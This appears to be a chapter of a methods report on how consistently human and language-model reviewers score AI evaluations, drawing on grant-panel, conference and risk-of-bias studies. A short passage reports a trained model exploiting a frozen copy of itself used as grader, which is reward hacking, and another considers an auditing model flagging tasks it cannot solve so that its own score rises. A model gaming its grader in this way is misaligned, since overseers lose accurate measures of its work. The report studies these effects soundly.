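Training may teach one team's habits, which other teams do not share. da Costa's trained students agreed perfectly with each other on whether the people measuring outcomes knew who had received which treatment, but their kappa with the experts was only 0.41, so they had learned a partly different reading. The experts used the same written rules, and one of them had trained the students. Agreement with complete outsiders can be even lower. Armijo-Olivo and colleagues held regular calibration meetings throughout their study, but their panel agreed with Cochrane barely more than expected by chance.

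A team's scoring habits are less of a problem if other teams can learn them. Rubric writers can publish the examples with the reasons for their scores, and have people from several institutions set the reference scores. They can then give an outside team only this material to check whether part of the standard was never written down.

Scored examples may also pull reviewers towards the scores they have seen. After seeing mostly weak evaluations, a reviewer might expect low scores to be normal, or might find a mediocre evaluation impressive by comparison. Reviewers may also reward a superficial feature of a high-scoring example. If the only example with full marks for preventing contamination has a private test set, they may give full marks to any benchmark with one, even if its developers have already sent the questions to several companies. In each case, reviewers would agree more often,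 but their scores would be no more accurate.

Using examples from every level, including at least two quite different ones for full marks, should reduce this effect. The reasons given for each example's score should refer to the anchor, so that reviewers don't score new evaluations by their resemblance to the examples. A team can test for the effect by training two randomly chosen groups of reviewers with the same rubric but different examples. If one group then gives higher scores to the same new evaluations, the examples are changing the standard that reviewers apply.

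### Choosing the better of two evaluations

Comparative judgement avoids scores altogether. A reviewer sees two evaluations and decides which is better, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. The method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. In a common version, if two evaluations have qualities a and b, the chance that a reviewer prefers the first is:

P = e<sup>a − b</sup> / (1 + e<sup>a − b</sup>)

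Severity does not appear in the formula, because a strict reviewer is strict about both evaluations. The first two evaluations in the table differ in quality by 2, so a strict reviewer and a lenient reviewer would each prefer the better one 88% of the time.

In education, comparative judgement can be highly reliable if judges make enough comparisons. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) covered 49 assessments and found that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons for each piece of work, and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. Each comparison involves two pieces of work, so comparing each of the 24 benchmarks in *BetterBench* 12 times would take 144 comparisons, and 30 times would take 360. That may be practical for school essays, but judging a benchmark can require reading a long paper, its appendices and some of the benchmark's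 test questions.

Some of the published reliability figures are also too high. To save effort, many systems use judges' earlier choices to pair work that seems close in quality. In *Investigating the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Tom Bramley (2015) used simulations to show that this can inflate the usual reliability statistic, which can be high even when judges choose at random. Studies that pair work at random, or compare the results of two separate groups of judges, avoid the problem.

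The larger problem with ranking AI evaluations is that a ranking doesn't show whether any of them is good enough. The best of 24 benchmarks may still be too weak to support a decision about releasing a model. Including a few evaluations of known quality would help place the others, but someone would first have to judge those few by another method. Reviewers may also struggle to compare a mathematics benchmark with a test for dangerous biological knowledge, and a preference without reasons doesn't show developers what to fix. Comparative judgement works better for narrow questions about similar evaluations, such as which of two coding benchmarks better represents a programmer's work. Reviewers may find it easier to choose between two such tests than to score either one.

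## Resolving disagreements between reviewers

Even well-trained reviewers score some evaluations differently, but readers usually want a single score. Adjudication is the procedure for reaching one. The reviewers for *BetterBench* talked until they agreed, and Reed and colleagues voted when discussion failed. Either way, another team might have settled on a different score. In 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had two committees judge the same 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report that on 24 of them, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

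### The main procedures

Teams often combine two or more of these procedures.

| Procedure | Steps | Added cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion to consensus | Reviewers score alone, compare reasons and talk until they agree | A meeting for each disputed evaluation | The junior reviewer gives way to the senior one |
| Third reviewer | A third person scores whatever the first two dispute | One more reading of the disputed criteria | Mistakes that the first two share never reach the third |
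| Majority vote | Three or more reviewers score alone, and the most common score wins | At least one more full reading | The majority outvotes the one person who found a real flaw |
| Averaging | The team takes the mean of the independent scores | Almost none | A 0 and a 2 become a 1 that neither reviewer supports |
| Lower score | The team takes the lowest independent score | Almost none | The strictest reviewer decides everything |
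| Delphi | Reviewers score anonymously, see a summary of all scores and reasons, and score again | Several rounds and someone to run them | Reviewers drift towards the middle without a new reason |
| Right of reply | The evaluation's authors see draft scores and can object | Waiting time and an answer to each objection | Authors contest only the low scores |

For a yes-or-no question, calling a third reviewer only when the first two differ gives the same answers as a majority vote of three, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, both procedures are right about 90% of the time, but calling the third reviewer only when needed takes an average of 2.3 readings instead of three.

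Voting is a poor way to decide whether a reported flaw is real, because most reviewers miss most flaws. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 2021 conference reviews and found that 81% of the issues were each raised by only one reviewer. A rule that required two reviewers to mention a flaw would have discarded all of these. Some of them were mistaken, since a language model checked concrete criticisms against the final papers and found that 18% were clearly refuted, though the authors may have corrected the papers after review. When one reviewer reports a flaw, the others should therefore check it against the document before anyone votes.

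Taking the lowest score makes the standard stricter with every added reviewer. If each reviewer wrongly marks down a sound evaluation 10% of the time, the final score is too low 19% of the time with two reviewers and 27% with three. This may be acceptable when false reassurance about a dangerous model would be worse than another round of testing. The 2021 conference did the reverse, accepting a paper if either committee recommended it, unless it had a fatal flaw. This let in 92 extra papers, and the exception kept out four.

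Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s, partly to keep the most senior or eloquent members of a group from deciding its forecasts. Its anonymity makes reviewers less likely to defer to one another, but they can still see what the majority thinks and may conform to it. Asking everyone who changes a score to name the passage or argument that changed their mind helps to distinguish reviewers who were persuaded from those who conformed.

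### When to call a third reader

Large essay-scoring programmes cannot hold a meeting about every essay, so they decide in advance how far apart two scores must be to require another reader. From 2005 to 2016, two readers each scored the essay in the SAT, an American college entrance test, from 1 to 6, and their scores were added. If the scores differed by more than one point, a third reader scored the essay.

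Suppose a programme adds two reviewers' scores together and sends them to a third reader if they differ by more than one point. Scores of 3 and 4 stand, for a total of 7, but scores of 2 and 4 go to the third reader. If the third reader gives a 4, averaging all three scores and doubling the result produces 6.7. Adding the two closest scores produces 8, as does replacing both original scores with the third reader's. If the third reader gives a 3 instead, averaging and replacement both produce 6, but the closest-scores rule could give 5 or 7 and needs a tie-break. The choice of rule can matter as much as the third reading, so a team should choose one before seeing any scores.

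The SAT rule's one-point threshold does not suit a short scale. Angulo's two coders, who scored disclosure from 0 to 2, disagreed about 35% of the time. Their results after merging neighbouring codes imply that about 21 of those 35 percentage points were one-step differences, so the rule would have sent only about 14% of the codes to a third reader. But one step is half the scale and can decide whether a document counts as fully disclosing something. For such a rubric, it would be better to send a third reader every two-step difference and any other disagreement that could change a published conclusion.

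Giraudeau, Leyrat and colleagues (2011), in *Peer Review of Grant Applications*, propose using the intraclass correlation to identify grant proposals whose reviews conflict enough to need discussion. The usual level of agreement matters because a gap between scores that is unusual among consistent reviewers may be ordinary among inconsistent ones. Checking only for disagreements will miss errors that both reviewers make, so the third reader should also score a random sample of the cases on which they agreed.

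### What discussion does in grant panels

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses panels of scientists to score applications for research money. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (*Your comments are meaner than your score*, 2017) recruited 42 experienced reviewers for four mock panels and gave them 25 real cancer research applications, with considerable overlap between panels. In each panel, three assigned reviewers scored each application alone, from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its applications, and every member gave a final score. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha.

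| | Assigned reviewers, before discussion | Assigned reviewers, after discussion | Whole panel, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a panel | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Between panels | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

Discussion seems to have produced substantial agreement within panels and none between them. For the applications that panels discussed, alpha within panels rose from −0.22 before discussion to 0.67 after. Alpha between panels was already −0.01 before discussion, so there was little agreement to lose. Using the pre-discussion figures for all applications understates the rise within panels and overstates the loss of agreement between them, because the later figures cover only the discussed applications. The panels may still have moved somewhat further apart, since the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points for the 12 applications that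 at least two panels discussed (p = 0.051).

For example, the assigned reviewers in two of the panels began with the same average score for one application, 3.0. In one panel, all three had moved to 4 by the end of the discussion. The chair then remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns and that 4 was a very good score, and all three changed to the worse score of 5. In the other panel, the average stayed at 3.0. Each panel had reached a settled view, but the applicant's result would have depended on which panel reviewed the application.

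Other panel members can also defer to the assigned reviewers. They are expected to score within the range that the assigned reviewers announce, or say openly that they are scoring outside it. *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) describes these members' scores as anchored to the announced ones. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* describes a funding round that brought in patients and other stakeholders, where agreement also seemed to improve after discussion but a perceived "hierarchy" among reviewers caused concern. A team can reduce the pressure to defer by locking everyone's scores before the meeting and having the most junior reviewer speak first.

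*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) examined reviewers' individual scores and written critiques, and found no agreement about the applications' quality or about how many strengths and weaknesses should lead to a given score. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent, but they varied in how they converted weaknesses into scores. A meeting that compares only final scores can therefore miss the real disagreement, which may be over how much a weakness should count.

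Erosheva, Martinková and Lee object in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity of grant* that all of these applications were good enough to win funding eventually. In their data on 72 applications to another programme, the reliability of a single reviewer was about 0.4 overall, but estimates for the best fifth of applications could fall to zero. Reviewers of AI evaluations would probably agree more than the mock panels did if some of the evaluations were plainly bad. The objection does not explain the contrast between agreement within panels and agreement between them, since both figures after discussion come from the same narrow range of applications.

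Other evidence also suggests that meetings achieve less than their cost implies. Pier's 2017 paper cites a Finnish experiment in which 30 reviewers were randomly divided into two panels that scored the same 65 applications. Discussion did not improve reliability. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line. Reviewers may also disagree little before they meet. In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework*, a study of European research grants, independent scores were already close to one another and to the consensus score.

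### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer and colleagues ran the second, larger one in 2021. The kappas in the table are calculated from the published counts.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
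| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

In both years, one committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 2021 figures slightly overstate how often the committees agreed, because they count as agreements 118 papers that were withdrawn after their authors saw the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers and kappa is 0.31.

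A conference has a limited number of places, so many splits between committees are close calls. The 2021 split rate falls to 16% if decisions that a committee marked as borderline are treated as compatible with the other committee's. The organisers later showed some committee leaders the other committee's reviews. In 48% of responses, the leaders said the paper could have gone either way, in 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Conference reviewers also judge novelty and importance, which a rubric for AI evaluations may leave out, but the result is still consistent with Armijo-Olivo's comparison of separate medical teams.

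The 2021 committees agreed only slightly more after authors replied and reviewers discussed the papers. The correlation between the committees' average scores rose from 0.575 to 0.586. If each average came from three reviewers, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a single reviewer's score a reliability of about 0.31. Reaching a reliability of 0.90 would require averaging the scores of about 20 reviewers per paper.

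The 2014 scores suggest that agreement within a committee can mislead. After adjusting for strict and lenient reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions particular to one reviewer. Their model therefore predicts a correlation of 0.50 between two single reviewers and about 0.75 between the average scores of two three-person committees. The observed correlation between committees was 0.55, lower than the model predicts, but Cortes and Lawrence compared it with the 0.50 figure and considered the two close. One possible reason for the lower agreement is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other, which would have inflated the model's estimate of how much their scores reflected the paper's quality.

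The committees also noticed different things. Liu and colleagues found that only 34% of reviewers' claims about a paper also came up in the other committee. In 2021, one committee flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. A shared checklist may help. Liu and colleagues built one from past reviews, and in a study with 20 people it reduced the error in ranking papers from 0.48 to 0.22, measured against the conference's own order. But a checklist can also lead every reviewer to neglect whatever it omits.

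Newer studies use models instead of a second real committee. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulates committees from reviews at another conference, ICLR, and comes close to the 23% split rate with three reviewers per paper. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites estimates that an accepted ICLR paper would be accepted again 75% of the time in 2017 and 66% in 2020. It also cites a simulation in which 47% of papers tied at the acceptance threshold when committees had two reviewers and scores on a ten-point scale were reduced to four levels. Averaging is therefore a poor way to separate evaluations scored on a rubric with few levels.

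### Two annotators and 120 agent runs

Im's study of AI customer-service agents is a useful model of adjudication. Two annotators independently answered three questions about each of 120 agent runs. They agreed 84% of the time on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, 75% on whether it had been right to change or leave the customer's data, and 65% on whether it had followed company policy. Because the annotators judged agent runs and not the quality of AI evaluations, these figures are weak evidence of how well reviewers would score a benchmark.

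Im had planned to hold one meeting if agreement was low. At that meeting, the annotators decided to judge policy compliance by the final state, so that an agent could correct a mistake along the way and still pass. Each then relabelled all 120 runs on that question alone. This raised percent agreement but not kappa, as described earlier. The new question was also narrower, since it excluded corrected mistakes. Im did not keep repeating the process to reach a target level of agreement, which would have made the final figure hard to interpret.

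The annotators still disagreed on 19 answers about requests, 31 about policy and 30 about data changes. These 80 disagreements affected 62 runs, more than half the sample. The annotators settled all of them in a meeting and wrote down a reason for each, although they were allowed to leave cases unresolved. They also added a rule for runs in which the customer confirms a request and then leaves before the agent carries it out, and applied it to all seven.

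Im kept the original answers, so the effect of the meeting could be tested. Leaving out every adjudicated answer changed the ranking of the study's four automatic evaluators on policy compliance, but not on requests or data changes. Any team can run this check on its own conclusions. The main weakness is that the two reviewers, Im and a colleague, settled their own disagreements, and an outsider might have decided some cases differently.

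### Hearing from the evaluation's authors

A right of reply lets authors point out evidence that reviewers missed. Reed and colleagues sent AI companies' safety teams summaries that included the reason for each score, so the companies could dispute specific judgements. Replies can correct plain mistakes, such as criticisms that the document shows to be wrong.

But replies can also add inconsistency. For 50 papers in the 2021 conference experiment, authors replied only to the committee that had given the higher scores, although the organisers had asked them to answer both independently. The committees accepted only two of these papers. AI developers also have little reason to report a score that is too high, so corrections will tend to raise scores even if each one is right.

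When a developer checks a review for scores that are too low, reviewers can ask a colleague to check just as carefully for scores that are too high. Reviewers should also decide what a developer's reply can contain. If the rubric covers only a published report, the developer can point to a page the reviewers overlooked but can't earn credit for new information in an email. The developer can add that information to the report, and reviewers can then score the new version. Reviewers should make the final decision and publish the developer's objection with their answer.

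### What to publish

Reviewers should save their independent scores before they see anyone else's, and the team should publish these scores with the final ones. Without the independent scores, nobody can calculate agreement or tell whether one reviewer always gave way. The team should also log each disagreement, its cause and the reason for its resolution, because scores alone may not show what changed. *NIH peer review* reports that only 43% of assigned reviewers who changed their overall score after discussion made corresponding changes to their scores on individual criteria.

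Here is a possible log for the invented laboratory test described earlier, in which the model could search the web, run Python and make "several attempts" at 120 written questions.

| Criterion | Independent scores | Cause of disagreement | Result and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0 and 1 | One reviewer missed the sentence about web search and Python | 1, because the report names the tools but not their limits |
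| Attempts | 0 and 1 | The reviewers differed on whether "several" counts as a number | 0, because the anchor requires an exact number |
| Whether the test measures practical skill | 0 and 2 | The reviewers differed on whether written questions can stand in for laboratory work | Split, 0 and 2, with both reasons published |

The first entry is a slip, and the second shows that the anchor needs an example. Rereading the report or adding an example would not settle the third, so the team should keep both scores. If the overall rating depends on which score is used, the team should publish both resulting ratings.

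### When disagreement should remain

To find out why they disagree, reviewers can read the same passage together and agree on what the criterion means. If they still differ, they may hold different standards. For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot help with a dangerous task because it failed ten attempts with ordinary tools. One reviewer might consider this enough evidence, while another wants the developer to try specialised training first. Their disagreement is partly about how much risk is acceptable, so rereading the report won't fully resolve it.

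Differences in expertise can also be valuable. *Registered report protocol*, on grant reviewing, notes that no reviewer has a complete overview of a field, so some disagreement is desirable. Cortes and Lawrence warn against treating consistency as the goal, because committees that chose papers by counting their references would agree for a bad reason. They add that if some errors are unavoidable, variation may stop reviewers from always rejecting the same kind of work.

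Choosing more similar reviewers is unlikely to remove most disagreement. In *Why do reviewers disagree*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that most of the effects of factors including reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise were small.

Publishing split scores can make a careless judgement look like a legitimate difference of opinion. A split should therefore appear only after both reviewers have checked the facts and given reasons that refer to the criterion. A regulator that needs one decision can still apply its own rule, such as requiring more tests whenever a reviewer gives a well-supported low score. If the same split recurs, the rubric's owners should openly choose a standard or divide the criterion in two. Otherwise each pair of reviewers will negotiate its own answer, and similar evaluations will get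 different scores depending on which reviewer argued better.

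## Using language models as reviewers

A language model can apply the same instructions to every evaluation, and its scores don't depend on which reviewer was more persuasive in a meeting. Researchers have tested models as reviewers mainly on clinical trials. Kappas between models and published human ratings have mostly fallen between 0.1 and 0.4, similar to those between separate human reviewers. Models have also found real faults in AI benchmarks for less than a dollar per task. But judging whether a whole evaluation supports its claim is harder than finding a faulty task, and there is little evidence on how well models do it.

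### Four roles for a model

In the most limited role, a model finds passages for a human to judge. *ROBoto2* (Hevia, Chintalapati and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for RoB 2. For each signalling question, it shows the reviewer three paragraphs from the trial report and a draft answer, which the reviewer can change. Ordinary code then applies Cochrane's algorithm. When two reviewers independently used the system on 20 trials, kappa for their answers was only 0.40, so seeing the same passages and drafts did not ensure that they agreed. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* describes a review that used ChatGPT in a similar way with PROBAST+AI, and humans made the final judgements.

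A model can also score independently as a second reviewer, or flag questionable human scores afterwards. In both cases, human reviewers should save their scores before they see the model's. If a model is the only reviewer, nobody catches its mistakes.

### Evidence from medicine

RobotReviewer, an early machine learning system, rates four items of the original Cochrane tool. Hirt, Meichlinger and colleagues (2021), in *Agreement in Risk of Bias Assessment Between RobotReviewer and Human Reviewers*, compared its ratings with Cochrane's for 190 trials from nursing reviews. Kappa was 0.60 for allocation concealment and 0.52 for sequence generation, but 0.04 for blinding of outcome assessment. On that last item, RobotReviewer rated about half of the trials "low", whereas Cochrane reviewers gave that rating to 22% of the trials they had rated.

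Newer models need only written instructions to assess a trial's risk of bias. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues, 2025) gave Claude 2 trial reports and any available plans. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (Rose, Bidonde and colleagues, 2025) gave ChatGPT‐4o only the methods sections. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT o3 with two sets of human ratings. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) had o3-mini-high rate each trial twice.

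| Study | Model | Tool and number of trials | Agreement with humans | Agreement between the model's own runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | Claude 2 | RoB 2, 100 | Kappa 0.22 | Stable for 68 trials over three runs |
| Rose and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o | Original tool, 75 | Kappa 0.22 | Kappa 0.62 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | Four models | Original tool, 100 | Kappa 0.27 to 0.39 | Kappa 0.47 to 0.71 |
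| Nyrhi and colleagues | Same four | RoB 2, 100 | Kappa 0.06 to 0.13 | Kappa 0.34 to 0.52 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | ChatGPT o3 | RoB 2, 50 | Kappa 0.23 with a new panel, 0.14 with published ratings | Not measured |
| Lai and colleagues | o3-mini-high | RoB 2, 29 | 73% and 76% of domain ratings | Kappa 0.39 to 0.86 by domain |

Like human reviewers, the models often did better when the report stated the answer. ChatGPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.54 on randomisation. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026), ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed completely with human reviewers on the formatting items of a reporting checklist, but agreed less on complex items about methods.

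Some models were more lenient than human reviewers and others were stricter, so the choice of model affects how strict the review is. In 18 cases, Claude 2 and Cochrane gave opposite ratings for a domain, one "low" and the other "high", and Claude gave the "low" rating in 16 of them. After rereading the trials, Eisele-Metzger and colleagues agreed with Cochrane in six cases and with Claude in none, and chose "some concerns" in the other 12. In Gandhi and colleagues' study, ChatGPT o3 was stricter than the humans, rating 34% of trials "high risk", compared with 22% for the new panel and 12% for the published reviews. In Nyrhi and colleagues' study, of the trials that humans had rated "high risk" under RoB 2, ChatGPT o3 gave the same rating to 55% and Gemini Flash 2.0 to 5%.

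Results also vary for other kinds of study. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.13 for GPT-4 with ROBINS-I. *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2* reports accuracy of 67% to 77% for four models, and *Assessing risk of bias of cohort studies with large language models* reports 81% to 83% for ChatGPT-4o, Moonshot-v1-128k and DeepSeek-V3. These percentages are not corrected for chance. The highest kappas that Eisele-Metzger and colleagues cite, 0.76 to 0.96 for Claude, come from a 2024 study by Lai and colleagues (a different Lai). That study used a modified version of the original tool with only two possible ratings, and its 30 trials came from three reviews.

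Models can also contradict themselves. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, had ten models answer RoB 2's signalling questions and rate each domain. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the domain rating that followed from its own answers 88% of the time, but only 45% of its assessments were consistent from start to finish. Not every mismatch is an error, because RoB 2 lets reviewers overrule the rating its algorithm produces if they give a reason. Still, using code to derive the ratings from the models' answers made the ratings more accurate. A model reviewing AI evaluations should likewise answer the separate questions and let a program work out the ratings.

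### Models that audit benchmarks

The clearest results for AI evaluations come from models that look for faults in benchmark tasks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced BenchGuard, which has a model compare a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and software set-up. In one task, the instructions asked for drugs in a chemical notation, but the scoring script looked for their names. Several rounds of human review had missed this mismatch.

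Experts had separately identified 24 faults in 50 biology tasks. Five models from three developers together found 20 of them exactly, while Claude Opus 4.6 alone found 13. The models evidently missed different faults, which is a reason to use more than one. Combining their findings also combines their false alarms, so BenchGuard sends its findings to experts instead of acting on them.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, ran a similar tool on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7 marked 25.7% of the tasks as having a major fault, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable. They tested the tool with Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark for AI agents whose maintainers had independently proposed corrections. The tool found 14 of the 21 faults exactly and three more in part. The researchers also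 checked 11 other findings by hand and fully confirmed eight.

The 25.7% figure is less certain than these tests might suggest. The large audit used a different model, and its auditor could not read records of agents attempting the tasks, whereas the auditor for Terminal-Bench 2 could. The share of tasks in which the audit reported major faults ranged from 13% in mathematics to 42% in safety and alignment. But the comparisons with independently known faults covered only coding, agent and science benchmarks, so they can't show whether safety benchmarks are really worse or whether the auditor wrongly flags more of their tasks.

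Neither tool scores a whole evaluation on a rubric. Goel, Hazra and colleagues' *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) comes closer. In that study, experts and a jury of three models judged research plans under the same guidelines, and the jury's majority vote agreed with the human consensus at a kappa of 0.30. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, classified 186 claims from research on how AI models work internally. The models' agreement with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.66 on the type of method and 0.56 on the strength of the claim. The second figure fell below the study's target of 0.6, and neither figure shows how often the classifications were correct.

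### Why models can agree and be wrong

A model can make the same mistakes each time it is run, as Im's judge of customer-service agents did. The two runs of o3-mini-high agreed most on the randomisation domain, with a kappa of 0.86, but the model matched Cochrane least often there. Its kappa with Cochrane on that domain, calculated from the published counts, was about 0.23. Across all domains and both runs, 55 of the model's 74 disagreements with Cochrane came from interpreting the same facts differently, so a third run would probably have helped little.

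Adding another model helps only if it makes different mistakes, so a pair of models that agrees more often can be a weaker check. Suppose two models each answer 20% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of questions, and about 6% of their shared answers are wrong. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every question, and 20% of their shared answers are wrong.

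Models often agree more with each other than with people. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), five models, a professional annotation team and a non-expert annotator labelled the same 90 items from a study of astronomy research. Kappa was 0.20 to 0.71 between models, 0.17 to 0.26 between models and the professional team, and 0.17 between the team and the non-expert. *M-GATE* (2026), a study of translation, reports average correlations of about 0.83 between model judges and 0.65 between models and humans. The models' agreement can't show whether they shared a correct reading that the humans missed or shared habits from similar training.

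Some medical reviews already use closely related models to rate studies. In *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Post-COVID-19 Condition*, four versions of Claude rated the studies and one of them, Opus 4.6, reconciled the results. Two authors sensibly made their own ratings before seeing the models' output. *Efficacy and Safety of Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* used two versions of Claude, GPT-5.2, and a Microsoft product based on GPT-5. Related models may agree because they share a habit, so a majority among them may not reflect several independent judgments.

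### When the humans disagree

Even a perfect model would match human ratings only as often as those ratings were right. Sahu (2026) raises this problem in *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*, a letter responding to the Claude 2 study. Agreement between Claude and Cochrane (kappa 0.22) was slightly higher than agreement among Minozzi's four raters (0.16), which could mean that Claude is as good as a trained reviewer or that neither is reliable. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* found significant differences between Cochrane's ratings and those of a new human panel.

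Gandhi and colleagues published all three ratings of each trial, so we can partly test whether inconsistent human ratings were the main reason for ChatGPT o3's poor agreement. The new panel and the original reviewers gave the same overall rating to 27 of the 50 trials. If inconsistency were the main reason, o3 should have matched the panel much more often on those 27 trials than on the other 23. It matched on 13 of the 27 (48%) and 10 of the 23 (43%). In 12 of the 14 mismatches on the 27 trials, it was stricter than both human teams. Human inconsistency therefore seems to explain little of the gap in this sample, although both teams may have been too lenient. Tests with planted flaws avoid that uncertainty because the tester knows the correct answer in advance.

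High agreement with published ratings can also be misleading, because the ratings may have been in the model's training data. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues left RoB 2's name out of their main prompt for this reason. A model could also reproduce published scores for well-known AI benchmarks, so new or obscure evaluations are a better test.

### How much the prompt matters

Claude 2's overall kappa was 0.19 with a short prompt, 0.22 with detailed instructions and 0.28 when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. The intervals overlap widely, so these results don't show that one prompt was better. The short prompt had the highest percent agreement and the lowest kappa, so the choice of statistic could change which prompt looks best.

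The wording of a prompt can also change how strictly a model grades. Goel and colleagues found that small models graded too leniently, and that telling the grader to list weaknesses first made it stricter and brought its scores closer to those of larger models. A team that tries many prompts on the same evaluations can choose one that fits those evaluations by chance. Rose and colleagues avoided this by using 25 trials to choose their prompt and 75 others to test it.

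### When a developer's model reviews its own work

A developer that uses its own model to review its own evaluation can change the prompt, rerun the review and publish the most favourable result. The model may also have unintended blind spots. Goel and colleagues trained Qwen-3-30B to write research plans while a frozen copy of the same model graded them. The copy's scores kept rising, but after about 120 training steps the scores from an outside grader, Claude 4 Sonnet, no longer kept pace. The copy's scores for efficiency in cost and effort also rose, while the outside grader's fell. Human experts preferred the trained model's plans overall 70% of the time but found them more feasible only 36% of the time. This is evidence that a model can learn to exploit its own weaknesses as a grader, but it doesn't show that models favour their developers.

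Benchmark audits create a less obvious conflict of interest. If a model tends to flag tasks it can't solve as faulty, removing those tasks will raise its own score, even if it doesn't favor its developer's models. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues' tool used a Claude model to audit SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% and changed the ranking of models. The study doesn't show that this bias occurred, but having a person or another developer's model confirm each fault would reduce the risk.

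Scores from two models are not enough to test for favouritism. Suppose developer A's model scores A's report three points above B's, while B's model scores A's report only one point above B's. The two-point difference could arise because A's model favours A, B's model favours B, or both. Scores from human reviewers or a third developer's model would help to distinguish these explanations.

### The case for using models

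Language models are cheap and fast enough to review every paper. BenchGuard audited 50 tasks with five models for less than $15. Claude 2 rated 100 trials three times each in about two hours. Crocker's reviewers needed almost six hours of staff time per trial, though they assessed several results for each. Bean and colleagues could double-code only 46 of their 445 benchmark papers, but a model could code all of them a second time. If the rubric changed, the model could also rescore every paper without access to its earlier answers.

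This repeatability has limits. When the four models in Nyrhi and colleagues' study repeated their RoB 2 assessments, they agreed with their own ratings at kappas of only 0.34 to 0.52. Companies can also change or withdraw models that run on their servers. A team that wants to repeat a review years later should save a model it can run itself, along with the prompt and the documents. It should also give the model those documents directly, because the models in that study failed to retrieve publicly available trial plans, even when they were instructed to and had correctly identified the registration numbers.

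Language models reviewing AI evaluations could start with facts that a reviewer can look up, such as the number of questions or attempts, and quote a passage to support each answer. Human reviewers would check every answer that conflicts with their own and a random sample of those that agree. For criteria such as whether a test measures the claimed ability, a model's reasons may point to a problem, but its score should not replace a human's until the team has measured the model's accuracy on that criterion.

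## Testing a rubric before its scores are used

A team can find out how far to rely on its rubric by running a reliability study, in which several reviewers independently score the same evaluations. Small studies give very rough estimates. If two reviewers score 30 evaluations and reach a kappa of 0.60 on a yes-or-no criterion, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.89.

### Planning the study

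The plan for testing a rubric should start from the decision the scores will inform. A developer who wants private feedback needs to know which criteria reviewers apply consistently. A public ranking depends on whether reviewers put evaluations in the same order. If a regulator will use a pass mark to help decide whether a model can be released, the study has to show how much a score would change if a different reviewer had given it.

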